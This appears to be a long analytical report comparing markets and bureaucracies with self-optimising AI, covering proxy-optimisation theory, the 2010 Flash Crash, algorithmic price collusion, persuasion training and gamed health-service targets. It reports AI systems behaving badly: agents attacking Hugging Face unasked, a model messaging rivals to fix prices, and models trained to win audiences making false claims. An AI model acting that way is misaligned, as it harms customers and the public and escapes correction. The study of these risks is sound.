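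The following July, Narayanan (2026) added a condition to this position in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a lecture to a machine-learning conference in Seoul. Narayanan defended the normal-technology view as correct "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement. Narayanan said that people should take that possibility seriously, but denied that any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

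In November, Kapoor and colleagues announced a new research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, whose first agenda item is to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. They placed themselves on a chart with two axes: how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and how seriously they take the obstacles in its way. They say many heads of AI companies score high on the first and low on the second, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who think that slowing the technology is the main way to stay safe. Other people see the obstacles clearly and want to keep existing institutions as they are. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both AI's power and the obstacles seriously. If clinical trials delay new medicines, for instance, they would ask how to make trials faster, while others would ignore the delay or accept it.

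Much of this carries over from their 2025 position, including the emphasis on the slow pace of human and organisational change. They still treat alignment as only one defence among several, and argue that society's ability to absorb shocks is the most neglected. One reason they doubt the more dramatic forecasts is that most tests of AI's research ability use tasks with answers that are easy to check. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended work, and they plan to repeat their own open-ended tests as models improve.

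Their view of AI development inside the laboratory has changed. In 2025 they expected the risks to come mainly from how people deploy AI. In the note on Anthropic's chart, Narayanan argues that people can stay in control as AI does more of the work, provided the process still needs them at enough points to see what is happening. That control could fail in a fully closed loop, in which AI develops its successors without human involvement. Narayanan thinks regulating this loop would be better than limiting computing power. A leading sceptic therefore now has in mind a specific development that would justify intervening before any harm had occurred.

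## The argument that markets and bureaucracies already behave this way

Sceptics point out that nobody has seen a machine escape human control for good. Supporters of the continuity argument reply that people have lived with something similar for centuries, because markets, companies and government departments also pursue narrow measures of success and can be very hard to stop.

Two science fiction writers popularised the comparison in December 2017. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), Ted Chiang argued that technology billionaires who dreaded a ruthless superintelligence were describing their own companies. Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization* (2017) quoted his line that they had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". Later that month, Charles Stross made a similar case in *Dude, you broke the Future!* (2017),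 a keynote to a hackers' congress in Leipzig. Boing Boing's *llcs are slow ais* (2017) summarised his argument that corporations are "slow AIs", which show what happens when people build machines to pursue one kind of growth above every moral consideration.

*Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (Richard Danzig, 2022) develops the comparison into a policy analysis. Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, counts all three as artificial intelligences because they handle more information than any one person could. They reduce the world to a few standard inputs, such as prices, boxes on a form or pixels, and find patterns in them. A market can price wheat or a Rembrandt without understanding what either is for. Danzig thinks people so often feel misjudged by these systems because the systems discard most of what makes each person an individual.

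The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi brought the same idea to a wide audience in an essay for the *Economist*, *Behold the AI shoggoth* (2023). They started from a joke among AI researchers, who draw language models as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask. Farrell and Shalizi argued that markets and bureaucracies are similar to language models but much older. In a longer version, *Shoggoths amongst us* (2023), Farrell credits the idea to a piece Shalizi had written more than a decade earlier. That piece argued that the Singularity, the moment when technology transforms human life beyond recognition, began with the Industrial Revolution. In *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies* (2025), the economist Brad DeLong writes that people caught up in these "slow-AIs" are often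 powerless.

### The form of the argument

All these writers are reasoning by analogy. LaCroix and Bengio (2020), in *Learning from Learning Machines*, set out how such reasoning works. It begins with the known likenesses between two things and the known differences. It then takes some further property of one thing and infers that the other plausibly has it too. Put this way, the continuity argument runs as follows:

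1. Markets and bureaucracies resemble many AI systems in having a proxy, adjustment and feedback.
2. They also differ from AI systems. They work at a human pace, for example, and depend on human staff.
3. Markets and bureaucracies have sometimes moved a long way from what people wanted, and the people they harmed could not correct them in time.
4. So it is plausible that powerful AI systems will do the same.

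LaCroix and Bengio use the analogy in the opposite direction, drawing lessons from machine learning for regulating companies, but the same tests of a good analogy apply. They take these tests from the philosopher Paul Bartha. An analogy is stronger when the similarities cause the inferred property, and weaker when the two sides differ in many ways or we know little about either. A modest conclusion is also easier to support than an ambitious one.

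Narayanan and Kapoor would agree with the modest conclusion that AI systems with poor scores will harm people and need regulating. The ambitious conclusion is that such systems could dominate society, and the third premise supports it only if markets or bureaucracies have themselves come close to doing so. The historical evidence is mixed. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) lists some of the institutions that people built to restrain earlier systems, including libel law for print and deposit insurance for banks. Farrell and colleagues add that these restraints worked unevenly, needed constant revision and took sustained effort to create. Danzig observes that such restraints usually followed a disaster. The United States set up its Securities and Exchange Commission after the stock market crash of 1929, and wrote new financial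 rules after the crisis of 2008.

Anyone who argues from the record of markets and bureaucracies has to accept all of it. The repeated harm supports those who warn about self-optimising AI, and the repeated correction supports the sceptics, but little of that correction came before the harm.

### Why pushing an incomplete score does harm

A mathematical result gives the analogy a common cause, which makes it stronger than a general resemblance. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a person who cares about several features of the world and a robot that works to raise a score that includes only some of them. All the features draw on the same limited resources, so once those are used up, more of one feature means less of another. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot's work settles at a final state, every feature missing from the score will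 be at its lowest possible level. If any missing feature were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it a little, use the freed resources on a feature that counts, and raise the score, so it would not have finished.

A hypothetical help desk shows what this can do to the person's welfare. The desk has ten staff hours a day. It spends x hours answering new calls, which the manager counts, and y hours following up old problems, which nobody counts, so x + y = 10. Suppose the true value of the service is √x + √y, so that each extra hour on either task adds less than the one before.

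| Hours on new calls (x, the score) | Hours on follow-up (y) | True value (√x + √y) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

As the manager pushes the score up from 2, the service improves until x reaches 5. After that, the score keeps rising but the service gets worse. By x = 8, callers get service no better than at the start, and the last hour does more damage (0.84) than the previous four combined (0.47). The early results are misleading because the score and the service improve together at first.

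Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also work out when the harm has no limit. Roughly, a big enough change to the world in any direction must be either impossible or bad, and at least one feature missing from the score must be able to fall very far. Under those conditions, optimising any incomplete score for long enough will push welfare below any given level. Diminishing returns like those in the example, together with some technical assumptions about how the features combine and the resources they require, are enough to meet the first condition.

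Without these conditions, the result can be quite mild. At the help desk, follow-up cannot fall below zero hours, so the value never drops below 3.16. If new calls mattered three times as much, so that the true value were 3√x + √y, the value would rise from 7.07 at x = 2 to a peak of 10 at x = 9, and would still be 9.49 at x = 10. Callers would be much better off than before, even though the manager had pushed an incomplete score to its limit. And if follow-up had its own staff, so that the two tasks did not share a budget, spending more time on calls would do no harm.

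The proof would apply equally if the robot were a sales department or a ministry, so the theorem strengthens the analogy. But it assumes that the robot pushes its score as far as it will go, and organisations made of people rarely do that. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon observed that people usually "satisfice", meaning they settle for something good enough. A help desk run by people who satisfice might drift to x = 6 and stay there.

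The example assumes that everyone agrees on a formula for weighing calls against follow-up. Farrell and Shalizi, who draw heavily on Simon in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, point out that public bodies often have no such formula. America's Depression-era works programme had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving the unemployed immediate help, and no calculation could settle how much of one was worth giving up for the other. Farrell and Shalizi conclude that optimisation cannot replace political judgement. Disagreement about what a score should include also makes incomplete scores more likely, and makes it harder to say exactly when a system has started to do harm.

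The theorem covers divergence but not resistance to correction, and the remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose depend on people being able to step in. One is to stop the robot from affecting anything its score doesn't measure, which they admit is hard when the list of such things is long and partly unknown. Another is to let people revise the score as they go. Each revision can bring an improvement if the robot doesn't waste resources, people choose the features they currently care about most, and the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

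The help desk example shows why the speed matters. Suppose software moves one more hour from follow-up to calls each day, starting at x = 2. A manager who checks every evening will see the value of the service fall from 4.47 to 4.45 on the fourth day and can move the hour back. If the manager checks only once a week, x will already be 9 and the value will have fallen to 4.00.

LaCroix and Bengio suggest why an organisation might also resist being corrected. If a company already making as much profit as the law allows would make more without a particular law, then that law is holding it back and the company is operating at the edge of what is legal. They cite corporate lobbying as strong evidence that this is common. Their mathematical argument applies to a simple class of problems, and they accept that in harder ones the best solution may lie well inside the rules. But lobbying is easy to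 observe, and it lets a company weaken the controls on it without anyone planning to take over anything.

### One analogy, opposite conclusions

People who accept the analogy disagree about what follows from it. Chiang sees it as a reason to worry about capitalism instead of superintelligence. Olsen reports in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* that Chiang also rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion in a later essay, finding it "less plausible" the more closely he examined its assumptions.

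In Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander replies to Chiang that a likeness to companies cannot show that fears of AI are absurd. He compares Chiang's reasoning to saying that people will never build a fusion power plant because stars are the real ones. Alexander agrees that companies and a future superintelligence are both non-human optimisers, but thinks this makes the danger more believable. Facebook's employees, for instance, know that offline friendships are valuable, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. The example is a good answer to the older sceptical argument that a sufficiently clever machine would understand what people want, because it shows that an organisation can have that understanding and still not use it.

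Several readers objected in comments on the post that Chiang's essay was about the dangers of capitalism and was never meant to prove AI safe. That seems a fair reading of its main purpose. But Chiang did try to explain why people fear AI, and Alexander is right that explaining people's fear cannot show whether they are wrong. Alexander also notes that Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the theory before Silicon Valley's billionaires took it up.

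Unlike either of them, Farrell and Shalizi conclude that AI is one more social technology, meaning a systematic way of reorganising relationships between people, and that it is a category error to expect large models to grow into agents with motives of their own. Markets let a battery maker buy lithium without knowing how anyone mines it, because the price sums up what the buyer needs to know. In the same way, Farrell and colleagues explain, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants whose letters helped to train it. People have always been tempted to treat markets and states as if they had minds, and Farrell and colleagues think people are now making the same mistake about AI.

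On this view, the important questions are what each system leaves out and who gains from the omission. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes how, in nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers did not have to inspect it. The owners of grain elevators learned to mix good grain with poor so that the mixture just qualified for a better grade. Farmers felt cheated, but found it hard to campaign against a system that looked purely technical.

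The category-error claim is a strong objection to the story of a machine that wants to rule. Farrell and Shalizi add that language models are "not, in fact, optimizers", because the optimising happens during training. They also cite a study by Hägele and colleagues (2026), which found that models become less coherent the longer they reason. Such a system is poorly suited to pursuing one goal, such as making paperclips, at the expense of everything else.

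The claim is weaker against the definition of domination used here, which does not require a system to want anything. Farrell and Shalizi themselves say that markets and bureaucracies have no intentions yet can devour older ways of life. If AI is the same kind of thing, it could also steer society away from what people want without intending to. It also makes little difference to the people affected whether the optimising happens inside a model or in the company that keeps retraining it.

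The claim is also partly about timing. In March 2025 Farrell and colleagues accepted that future systems might be more like intelligent agents, but said that existing ones were very far from that and that scaling up large models would not close the gap. By July 2026 OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. Crowds and markets also do things that nobody asked for, so the attack does not prove that the agents had minds of their own. But a library catalogue cannot attack anything, so the comparison with one is now much less convincing.

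Farrell and Shalizi say they are not trying to test their view scientifically against the idea of superintelligence. Their "hesitant bet" is that bureaucracies using language models will be less open to control than critics fear or supporters hope, because nobody can see exactly what the models filter out. They also expect that people harmed by these systems may struggle, as the farmers did, to explain what is happening to them. Either outcome would make a harmful system harder to correct, even without a takeover.

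### Whether the argument proves too much

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2022) uses the analogy to challenge the case for fearing AI. The usual argument is that superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, that most of those goals will be bad for people, and that the systems will therefore probably take control of the future from humans. Grace replaces "AI systems" with "corporations". Corporations pursue goals, can do far more than any individual, and seek profit, which is not the same as human welfare. By the same reasoning, they should have destroyed us or taken control. They cause real problems, but few people think those problems threaten humanity's existence, so Grace concludes that the argument must be missing something.

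The obvious reply is that corporations are different. They are made of people, who can rein them in, and they may not be clever or coherent enough to take over. Grace accepts that this might be right, but points out that the argument for AI risk would then have to mention these differences and show that AI lacks the same limits. (Grace still considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, though not overwhelmingly likely.)

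Supporters of the continuity argument need AI to be similar enough to a corporation for the history to count as evidence, but different enough to explain why the outcome could be worse. These claims are compatible, because the similarities concern what pushes a system off course and the differences concern what restrains it. But the history is then evidence only about what pushes AI off course. Whether AI is less restrained than a corporation has to be settled with evidence about AI, for each difference separately.

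Speed best supports the case for fearing AI. Danzig notes that the controls on markets and bureaucracies developed alongside them over centuries, and expects intelligent machines to allow less time for reflection and reaction. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy depends on having that time. The largest language models are a partial exception. Farrell and Shalizi point out that these models are so expensive to train that companies update them only at long intervals, so a model may act very quickly while its underlying rule of behaviour changes slowly. The cheaper models that choose advertisements and social media posts can change much faster.

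A company that wants a second good branch has to find and train staff, but a developer can run another copy of an AI system on any suitable computer. A flaw in the system can therefore reach thousands of workplaces at once. The developer can also correct every copy at once, which no minister could do with thousands of clerks, but it loses this advantage when the copies are on other people's machines.

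Coordination is harder to judge. Orders in a large organisation lose detail as they pass through layers of managers, and staff often adapt them. Dean Ball, who went on to draft much of the Trump administration's plan for AI, predicted that managers would soon be able to say "jump" and have millions of AI agents ask "how high?" If he is right, AI would remove much of the friction that now limits large organisations, though managers would be the first to gain power. Farrell and Shalizi think Ball misunderstands bureaucracies, since much of their coordination comes from staff adjusting to one another and to local conditions. An organisation that lost this ability might do its job worse even if it followed orders more faithfully.

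Grace gives another reason to doubt that AI systems will pursue their goals very consistently. A thermostat pushes a room towards 20 degrees, but a system that pursued that temperature with perfect consistency would also rebuild the house, pay for research and perhaps start a mining company to supply the materials. Most useful software is much more like the thermostat. Employers often prefer staff who follow predictable rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways, and Grace expects a similar preference to have some influence on which AI systems people buy. This supports the sceptics if buyers can tell in advance which systems will behave predictably.

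The limits of human staff may be the most important difference. Shalizi writes in *On Shoggothim* (Three-Toed Sloth, 2023) that markets, corporations and states "actually run on human beings". Staff get tired, disagree, leak documents and sometimes refuse. Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is a recent example, although one resignation does not stop a company. Alexander's point about Facebook also shows how little employees' private views may affect what their employer does. Even so, every harmful institution has needed many people to keep turning up for work. An organisation in which AI did all the work would not need them, and no government or large company has ever operated that way.

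## Markets run by algorithms

Parts of the financial markets already run for seconds or minutes at a time without anyone making decisions. Shops, petrol stations and landlords let software set many of their prices, and researchers have trained language models to compete for customers and votes.

### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes, in what is now known as the Flash Crash. It began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Investors use it to bet on the whole stock market or to protect against a fall. It trades only electronically, and no trader has a duty to keep buying when the price drops.

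Investors feared that a European government would default, and by 2.30 p.m. the Dow Jones index was already down about 2.5%. Standing offers to buy the E-mini had shrunk from $6 billion in the morning to about $2.65 billion, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade publication's account of the official inquiry. At 2.32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as insurance for shares it owned. The program kept its sales at 9% of the trading volume in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale took.

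Here, 9% of volume was a proxy for an amount that could be sold without moving the price much, since a busy market can usually absorb a large sale. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas one of similar size that the company had made within the previous year, using both human and automated selling, took five hours.

The early buyers included high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell very quickly and rarely hold anything for long. In *The Flash Crash* (2010), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used confidential trading records to identify 16 such accounts among more than 15,000. Together the 16 rarely held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not absorb a sale of 75,000. They built up a holding of about 3,300, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2.41 and 2.44 as the market fell. They also traded heavily with each other. In 14 seconds just before prices hit bottom, they traded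 more than 27,000 contracts, almost half of the total volume, but their combined holding grew by only about 200.

All this trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute and the program sells 9% of that number, or 900, in the next. If fast traders resell the same contracts to one another until the volume reaches 30,000, the program sells 2,700, although no more investors want to buy. During the actual crash, volume per minute was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day, so a program following the 9% rule would sell nearly eight times as fast.

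By 28 seconds past 2.45 p.m., the price had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes, and standing offers to buy were down to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds, though traders could still place and cancel orders. Buyers came back, and the price rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes, even though the fund's program kept selling until 2.51.

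Individual shares took longer to settle. Many firms' trading systems had shut themselves down, and their staff had to work out whether the data were wrong or there had been a disaster they hadn't heard about. With so few buyers left, some shares sold for a penny, while others sold for $100,000. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier. The exchanges cancelled these trades after the market closed, but let many other sales at poor prices stand. The plunge briefly wiped out $862 billion, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC approves halts for S&P 500 stocks after 10% swings* (2010). The Dow fell nearly 1,000 points during the afternoon but closed only 348 points down, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *SEC Approves Stock-By-Stock Circuit Breaker Rules* (2010).

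Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that the high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by selling when buyers were scarcest. In the published version of their paper, they report that the relationship between these traders' holdings and price changes was the same during the fall as on the three days before. The traders' programs were working normally, but the market could not absorb their usual pattern of trading.

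The official report drew partly on this team's early analysis, so the two accounts do not independently confirm each other. Outsiders also cannot easily check the confidential records. Nanex, a market-data firm, argued that the fund's program never placed orders that would execute immediately, but two other researchers examined the program's trading and found that half its orders were of that kind.

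The selling program followed the same 9% rule throughout, so by this report's definition it was not a self-optimising system. It was closer to a thermostat than to the shop's self-adjusting prices in the earlier example. It did harm because it was part of an amplifying loop, which can amplify the effects of a fixed rule as easily as those of a changing one.

An automatic five-second pause that the exchange had installed beforehand stopped the fall at 2.45, too quickly for people to have discussed it first. The older safeguards covering the whole stock market did not trigger. On 10 June the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved a five-minute halt for any S&P 500 share whose price moved 10% within five minutes, and in September it extended this to about a thousand large companies and some funds. Regulators later replaced these halts with price bands. WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies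 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules* gives the limits as 5% for the most heavily traded securities and 10% for the rest, doubled around the opening and close of trading.

This is a good case for the sceptics. The crash did real harm, but Kirilenko and colleagues think such crashes probably have little effect on how well markets allocate resources and risks. They recommend more short pauses in trading, and argue against taxes on fast trading because traders would pass the cost on to slower investors. The case also shows that people may have to oversee a very fast system through rules written in advance, since they will be too slow to step in.

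### How two programs can learn to keep prices high

Software that sets retail prices may change its own pricing rule as it learns. Automated pricing was already common in 2015, when over a third of sellers in a sample of more than 1,600 best-selling Amazon items used it. This raised the possibility that competing programs would learn to overcharge customers together, even if their owners never spoke to each other.

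Suppose two shops can each charge a high price or a low one. Each makes £10 a day if both charge the high price and £6 if both charge the low one. A shop that undercuts a high-priced rival makes £15 that day and leaves the rival with £2. If they competed for only one day, each shop would do better with the low price whatever the other did. But they compete every day, and the rival may respond. If an undercut leads to two days of low prices before both shops return to the high price, the undercutter gains £5 on the first day and loses £4 on each of the next two.

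A program can discover this by trial and error. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, studied programs that use *Q-learning*, a simple method in which the program keeps a table of estimates. For each recent combination of prices, the table contains an estimate of the profit that each possible next price will bring in the long run. After every round the program updates one entry:

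new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next round)

Here α is the learning rate, which sets how far one result can shift the estimate, and δ is the weight given to the next round's profit compared with this round's. The program usually chooses the price with the highest estimate, but it sometimes picks one at random to gather information.

With δ at 0.95, charging the high price for ever is worth £200 to each shop in the example. Undercutting once and then going through the two days of low prices is worth about £197.60. Suppose a program wrongly estimates the value of undercutting at £205, but has good estimates for the days that follow. If α is 0.1, each attempt at undercutting moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards £197.60, and after eleven attempts it drops below £200. From then on the program usually keeps its price high. If the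 rival's program learns the same thing, both prices stay high without the programs exchanging any messages.

In the actual experiments, the programs could choose from many prices and began with no knowledge of the market. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each set of conditions. The programs typically settled on prices well above the competitive level and somewhat below what a monopolist would charge. When one program cut its price, the other temporarily lowered its own as punishment, and prices then gradually rose again. Prices also stayed well above the competitive level with three or four sellers, though the effect weakened as the number grew. The effect persisted when the sellers had different costs and when demand was uncertain.

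The punishments matter because high prices alone could mean that the programs had learned badly. In an earlier study, programs with no memory of past prices, and so no way to punish anyone, restricted supply even more than programs with a memory. A business would probably soon replace software that was bad at making money, but it has much less reason to replace software that has found a profitable strategy.

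The main weakness of the result is that the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle down, although prices began to rise much earlier. 300,000 rounds would last 34 years at one price change an hour, or about seven months at one a minute.

*Artificial Collusion*, a paper in the journal *Management Science*, argues that such timescales are irrelevant to a real firm. It also objects that the competitors in these experiments all start the same algorithm at the same moment with the same settings. Real firms might need an explicit agreement to synchronise this closely, which would make them an ordinary cartel. They would also have a reason to switch algorithms, since the first alternative pricing rule tested in the paper did better than Q-learning. The paper concludes that competition authorities do not yet have reason to be very suspicious of pricing algorithms, except where firms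 use them to carry out a cartel agreement or design them to collude.

### German petrol stations

These objections apply to one kind of program in a simulated market, so evidence from real markets is especially useful. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Because they did not know which stations had bought the software, they looked for sudden, lasting changes in how each station set its prices. Most of these changes came at about the time the software went on sale.

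Simply comparing stations with and without the software could be misleading, because stations might adopt it when their profits are already changing. Assad and colleagues therefore used decisions by the brands' headquarters to help separate the software's effect from each station's own circumstances. They found that profit margins rose only where a station had local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all had adopted the software.

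This pattern fits weaker competition much better than it fits improved demand prediction, which should also have helped stations with no competitors. In a 2020 working version, Assad put the average rise in margins at 9% where there was competition, and at 28% in two-station markets where both stations had adopted the software. These figures are for the margin, not the pump price, so if a station makes 8 cents on a litre, a 28% rise adds a little over 2 cents.

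The study does not show how the software worked. It may have learned to avoid price wars, as in the experiments, or it may have followed a fixed rule, responding to every price cut so fast that cutting prices was no longer worthwhile. There was no direct evidence that the stations or the software companies had done anything anticompetitive. Drivers can pay more even without an explicit agreement, which is a problem for regulators because competition law usually targets such agreements.

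### Language models and rent software

Language models weaken the objection that learning takes too long, because they start with a great deal of knowledge about business. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, first circulated in 2024) tested such models as price-setters in simulated markets with few sellers. The models quickly reached prices above the competitive level without instructions to collude, and apparently harmless changes to the wording of their instructions greatly affected how high prices went. Financial trading may have a similar problem. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) reported that trading programs that learned by trial and error could also sustain unusually high profits without communicating.

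In February 2026 the testing company Andon Labs described a more blatant case. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, while running a simulated vending-machine business against other models, wrote to its competitors to arrange common prices. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. A human manager who did this would be breaking the law in most countries, and investigators could find the messages.

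The main legal dispute has been over rents. RealPage, an American company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords, and for years it used private data from competing landlords. The news organisation ProPublica drew wide attention to the practice in October 2022. The Justice Department and eight states sued in August 2024, and in November 2025 the department proposed a settlement under which RealPage would stop using competitors' recent private data to recommend rents and would accept a court-appointed monitor. RealPage did not admit wrongdoing. In October 2025 New York passed a law against software that coordinates rents between landlords, and California passed a broader one on pricing algorithms shared by competitors.

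Authorities did act, but about three years passed between the first wide publicity and a proposed settlement, and tenants were signing leases throughout. RealPage was also a fairly easy target, because the competing landlords' data went through a single company that the government could sue. The new laws are aimed mainly at such arrangements and would be much harder to use against two sellers whose separate programs had each learned, from public prices alone, that undercutting is unprofitable.

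### Training language models to win

Competition can also affect what companies tell their customers. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training language models to win over an audience makes them less honest. The title refers to an essay by Scott Alexander about competition that pushes everyone to sacrifice something they value.

El and Zou had two small, freely available models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for real products listed on Amazon, campaign statements for real political candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions. Another language model played twenty people with different personalities, who each commented on the two versions and chose one. El and Zou then trained the writing model to produce more text like the version the majority preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, they also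 trained it to predict the audience's comments.

They tested the trained models on new products, candidates and stories, against the untrained originals. A separate language model checked the messages for false or harmful content. The results for text feedback were:

| Task and model | Share of contests won against the untrained model | Messages flagged as false or misleading, before and after training |
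|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which was not in the product description. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from "at least 78" to 80. Campaign statements also became more populist, with more attacks on political enemies. These changes appeared even though the models were instructed to stay truthful.

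The percentages in the paper's summary are relative increases, which make the changes look larger than they do in the table. The 188.6% rise in social media disinformation is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts, which is still substantial at about 32 more posts in a test of 1,024. But the 14% rise in deceptive marketing by Llama was only about three more pitches, and Llama's social media posts became more accurate with training. When El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience defined by age, income and similar facts instead of personalities, training still helped the models win contests. Misleading sales pitches and populism also increased on average, but election disinformation did not.

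The improvement in persuasion carried over to real people, at least for sales. In 925 comparisons, participants preferred the trained Llama's product description 56.2% of the time, almost the same rate as the simulated audience. But they were only choosing between descriptions, and could not receive the watch case and return it. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish made-up claims, which could reduce the problem.

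The sales results also raise a doubt about the "bargain". Llama won about 59 more contests per thousand than an even split, but only about 26 pitches per thousand were flagged as misleading. Even if every one of those pitches won because of its false claim, most of the gain must have come from something else. A company could perhaps filter out the false claims and keep most of the extra sales, but it would need a reason to do so. The audience's choice is an incomplete score of the kind in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, since accuracy counts only when it helps to win. El and Zou also note that the public usually bears the harm from deception unless a court holds the company liable.

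Some safeguards already exist. When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models on the election task, the company's system rejected the job. They found no comparable barrier to training for sales or social media attention.

### How the cases compare with the six conditions

A sceptic can fairly say that the harm in all these cases was limited, that people wrote the objectives, and that regulators acted when real markets went badly wrong. The point about objectives is strongest for the Flash Crash, because the fund's own instruction to ignore the price lost it money and so gave it a strong incentive to write a better one.

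Owners have less reason to correct pricing software, because it makes the profit they want and the people who lose are customers, who cannot change the program. Correction has to come from competitors or the state. Competitors will not provide it if their own programs have also learned to keep prices high, and the state may find no agreement between the firms to prosecute. The same difficulty could arise with persuasive language models. Based on the figures for Llama, a seller who refused to train one would win about 44 contests in 100 against a rival who did.

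| Condition | Flash Crash | Pricing software | *Moloch's Bargain* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | Yes: a share of trading volume | Yes: profit | Yes: the audience's choice |
| Adjustment | No: the rule stayed at 9% | Yes in the experiments, unknown at the petrol stations | Yes |
| Feedback | Partly: sales helped raise the volume that set the next sales, but no rule changed | Yes in the experiments: each program's prices shaped what the other learned | Partly: the models learned from their own messages, but the audience stayed the same |
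| Divergence | Yes, for minutes | Yes for customers, no for owners | Yes in most tests |
| Resistance to correction | Mostly no, though some investors' losses stood | Partly: slow for rents, and hard to prosecute without an agreement | No: the researchers controlled the training |
| Self-improvement | No | No | No |

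## Bureaucracies run by targets and automated rules

A company's accounts show whether it is making money, but a hospital or benefits office has no equivalent figure. Governments therefore score public services on measures such as how long patients wait or how much money officials recover from claimants. If bureaucracy is a social technology, as Farrell and Shalizi argue, any such score will leave something out. This matters most when people's jobs depend on the score.

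### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

*Goodhart's law* holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The economist Charles Goodhart drew it from British attempts to control inflation through targets for the money supply. *What's measured is what matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) explains that people change their behaviour when they know someone will use their data to control them.

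One of their examples is Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998. A statistician later showed that monitoring deaths at doctors' practices would have identified Shipman in 1988. But Shipman seems to have been able to stop killing when he had reason to think he was suspected. If he had known the death rate that would trigger an inquiry, he would probably have stayed below it while innocent doctors would have come under suspicion.

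Under *Campbell's law*, named after the American social scientist Donald Campbell, the more heavily officials rely on a number when making decisions, the more pressure people feel to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the work it was meant to monitor. This goes further than Goodhart's law because the work itself can get worse, as well as the number becoming a worse guide to it.

### Waiting times in the English health service

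From 2001 the British government gave each public health care organisation in England a yearly star rating. The ratings combined about 50 kinds of target, a few of which counted most. Managers with poor results faced public shaming and a greater risk of losing their jobs, a regime that Bevan and Hood call "targets and terror".

Reported performance improved. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004, even though more people were using the departments. By March 2003, almost nobody in England had waited over a year for a planned hospital admission. In the rest of the United Kingdom, which had no star ratings, the share of patients on the waiting list who had waited that long was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

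From 1996, ambulance services were supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but some managed only 40% in 1999–2000. Once the target became central to their ratings, even the worst service reached nearly 70%. But inspectors found that a third of services had "corrected" their response times. In accurate records, the number of responses declines gradually as the minutes pass, but the altered records had a spike at eight minutes. This strongly suggested that staff had recorded slightly late arrivals as being within the limit.

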